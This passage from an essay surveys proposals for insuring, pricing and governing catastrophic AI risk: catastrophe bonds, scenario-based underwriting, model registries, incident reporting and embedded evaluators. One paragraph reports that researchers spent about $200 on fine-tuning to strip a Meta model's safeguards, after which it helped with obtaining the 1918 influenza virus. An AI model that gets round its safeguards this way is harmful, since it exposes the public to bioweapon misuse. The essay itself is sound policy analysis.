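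Others have proposed ways to cover larger losses. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, recommend catastrophe bonds, which already exist for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund, and the developer pays them a yearly fee. If a defined catastrophe happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the fund per year. Investors would want that 2% plus another four to six times as much for taking an unfamiliar risk:

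yearly fee = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the fund

If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support a fund of roughly $350–500 million, at most half of the $1 billion in damage at which California's definition of catastrophe begins. The 2% is an assumption, and at 0.5% the same fees would support a fund of $1.4–2 billion. Reti, who runs a company that quantifies AI risk, and Weil suggest that weak demand for the bonds would indicate that the risk is higher than people assumed, but it could equally mean that investors didn't trust the definition of a catastrophe.

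*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer owned jointly by the frontier developers, which would set standards and review its members' incidents. Developers would have a reason to watch each other, though they would also share an interest in low premiums. Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure developers and charge them according to their risk. A government can pay for much larger disasters than an insurer can, but it would then have to make the risk estimate it had hoped to leave to the market. Trout adds that even governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe.

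### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

Insurers need to know what they are insuring against. In *Dark Speculation*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three co-authors argue that AI risk analysts are stuck on identifying possible disasters, which they must do before they can assign probabilities. Much of the list of these disasters, called the "event space", is blank for AI. With a new medicine, by contrast, doctors may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to detect it.

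People also tend to fill in the list with disasters that have already happened. Carpenter and co-authors call this the Lucretius problem. They divide catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have occurred. An analyst who relies only on past disasters assigns zero probability to the first two groups.

One proposal pairs scenario writers with insurance underwriters. The writers describe a possible catastrophe in detail, including what causes it and what might stop it. The underwriters then estimate its likelihood and cost, and the two groups repeat the process. In a simple version of the proposal's mathematical model, disasters occur at random at some average rate and each causes a loss of random size, so every new scenario adds to the expected harm.

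In an invented example, ransom attacks on hospitals cost $200 million a year, and that is all the past record contains. The writers then describe an attack on the power grid, which the underwriters think has a 1-in-500 yearly chance of happening and would cost $50 billion. They also describe an engineered pandemic, with a 1-in-10,000 chance and a cost of $2 trillion. The total becomes:

$200 million + $100 million + $200 million = $500 million a year

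The two imagined disasters account for more than half of the total, although neither has happened. Carpenter and co-authors find that their process estimates risk better than observed events alone, given certain assumptions about the cost of writing and pricing scenarios. But estimates based only on observed events are easy to improve on, because they always miss unprecedented ones. The result doesn't show that real underwriters can tell a 1-in-10,000 chance from a 1-in-100,000 one, and they would have no more experience of AI pandemics than the forecasters who disagreed in 2022.

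Keeping the story writers separate from the underwriters should help, according to the model. A vivid story can seem more likely than it is, and underwriters who didn't write it have less reason to defend it. The stories could be useful even if the numbers are poor. Hospital staff who read a detailed account of an attack on their network may notice that their backups are on the same network.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government copy for AI an exercise the Treasury already runs for terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created a programme in which the government pays most of the insured losses from a very large terrorist attack. Since 2016, the Treasury has also sent insurers a yearly "data call". As part of this, it describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers how much it would cost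 them.

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud-computing provider with malicious software at about the same time. The Treasury gives the exact location of the crash and tells insurers to assume that the provider restores service within a week. Insurers estimate their losses and how much they and the government would each pay. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of those required to do so respond. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs only $4–7 million a year to run.

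A version for AI would be cheap and would produce estimates from hundreds of companies instead of a small panel. Many of the losses would also be familiar to insurers, who can estimate the cost of a week without cloud computing whether a terrorist or an AI agent caused the failure.

However, the data call's scenario question covers how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is. Copying it would improve estimates of severity, but someone else would still have to supply the probability. The answers would also mainly measure insured losses. If insurers keep excluding AI from their policies, even an enormously damaging scenario could barely appear in their answers, unless the government also asked about losses they don't cover. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might be global or set off others, which would make it much harder to price than an attack on a few buildings.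 They think the only way to find out whether insurers can price it is to have them try.

### Finding out what the companies know

Some of the missing evidence already exists inside AI companies. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield argues that governments should first make sure they can see what developers are building, and write detailed safety rules later. In 2023, Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of frontier models.

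Under the proposal, developers would tell the government how large a model is, what data and how much compute went into it, how they tested it, and what they know about its abilities and risks. The information would stay confidential. Developers wouldn't have to run any particular test or meet any standard, but they could be punished for leaving things out.

Guha and colleagues thought a registry based on catastrophic capabilities would be hard to run because nobody could say which models qualified. Hadfield avoids this problem by proposing to register the most advanced models, with the threshold initially set just above the largest model available in 2023. This threshold is meant to capture models the government knows little about, whether or not they are dangerous, so setting it doesn't require an estimate of risk. It would still need frequent updates, since developers can now build very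 capable models with less compute.

Businesses would also have to check that any model they bought was registered, as employers check that a new employee has the right to work. The government could then quickly stop most commercial use of a model by suspending its registration. Officials would need a reason to do so, however, and would therefore still have to decide how much risk is too much. Suspension would also do little to stop criminals from running a downloaded model on their own computers.

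Besides keeping a registry of what companies already know, governments can collect reports of incidents that happen after release. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the system through which pilots and air traffic controllers report safety problems. The database would give insurers some of the loss records they lack. Several laws already require reports of serious incidents, and in October 2026 a new White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences, Eastland reports. But the legal basis for such threats is uncertain, and a company might report less if each report could be used against it in court.

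Outside experts could also work inside the companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on every frontier developer to accept such evaluators. The evaluators would control what they published, and no developer could own them, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on their findings.

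These conditions deal with money from AI companies, but there are other ties. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations share staff, board members and funding linked to effective altruism. Because of this shared funding, a regulator shouldn't treat agreement among three of them about a model as three independent opinions, though the funding doesn't make their findings wrong. Public funding would help, as would including evaluators who are more sceptical of catastrophic risk.

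Hadfield goes further and proposes regulatory markets, in which governments license private companies to regulate AI developers. The government would set the safety outcomes, and the private regulators would compete to find the best ways to achieve them. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five private evaluators, whose approval would help companies in court, while a California bill offering developers protection from lawsuits failed in 2026, according to Weil.

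Regulatory markets are promising for harms that happen often. A government could license a private regulator for hiring software and withdraw the licence if discrimination didn't fall. But catastrophes are rare, so a negligent private regulator and an excellent one would probably both have a perfect record for years. The government would have to judge their methods instead of their results, which requires some of the expertise it was relying on them to provide.

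### Acting before the evidence arrives

Some legal scholars think governments already know enough to impose stricter rules. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin want governments to regulate AI as a technology, starting during research and development, as well as particular uses such as hiring or medical software. They argue that nobody can yet be certain of AI's costs or benefits, and that this uncertainty favours precaution.

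Their reasons mostly concern the technology itself: AI systems develop abilities that their designers didn't plan, developers can't fully explain how the systems work, and anyone with a copy can make more. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment with a model that cost Meta an estimated $5 million to train. The model refused to help someone obtain the 1918 influenza virus until researchers spent about $200 on further training to remove its safeguards. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that instructions aren't the hardest part of making a biological weapon, so the experiment is better evidence of weak safeguards on downloadable models than of the model's ability to cause a pandemic.

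In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), Noam Kolt argues that AI companies have little incentive to prevent harms that fall on society as a whole, and that lawmakers have concentrated on more immediate problems. A black swan is a rare event with extreme consequences that people tend to overlook beforehand. Kolt wants regulation to prepare for large-scale harm as public health agencies prepare for pandemics.

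The opposing view is that governments should wait for evidence that AI adds to the risk people already face. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on possible AI disasters, accepts some safety restrictions but says they should be "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks". Its main concern is that rules that reduce competition between developers, or allow only a few people to use advanced AI, could concentrate power and cause a different kind of disaster.

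Rules based on unmeasured risks are also hard to evaluate. If a government restricts a model and no attack follows, the restriction may have worked or there may never have been any danger. A company can't easily prove that the rule is unnecessary, so it may stay in force for years. But a regulator that has measured how much a model helps novices can repeat the trial and relax the rule if the effect disappears.

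Good evidence of marginal risk may come too late, because trials are slow and developers keep releasing new models. Much of the other evidence belongs to the developers, and Hadfield notes that the only people who could answer some important questions may be bound to secrecy. If a government waits for proof without requiring disclosure, it lets developers decide when, or whether, to provide it.

Both sides rely on some estimate of the risk. Arbel and colleagues can justify precaution without an exact probability, but a government would still need a rough one to choose between a registry and a ban. People who want to wait assume that the danger in the meantime is small enough to accept. That assumption is easier to defend for a model the developer can still withdraw than for one with downloadable weights.
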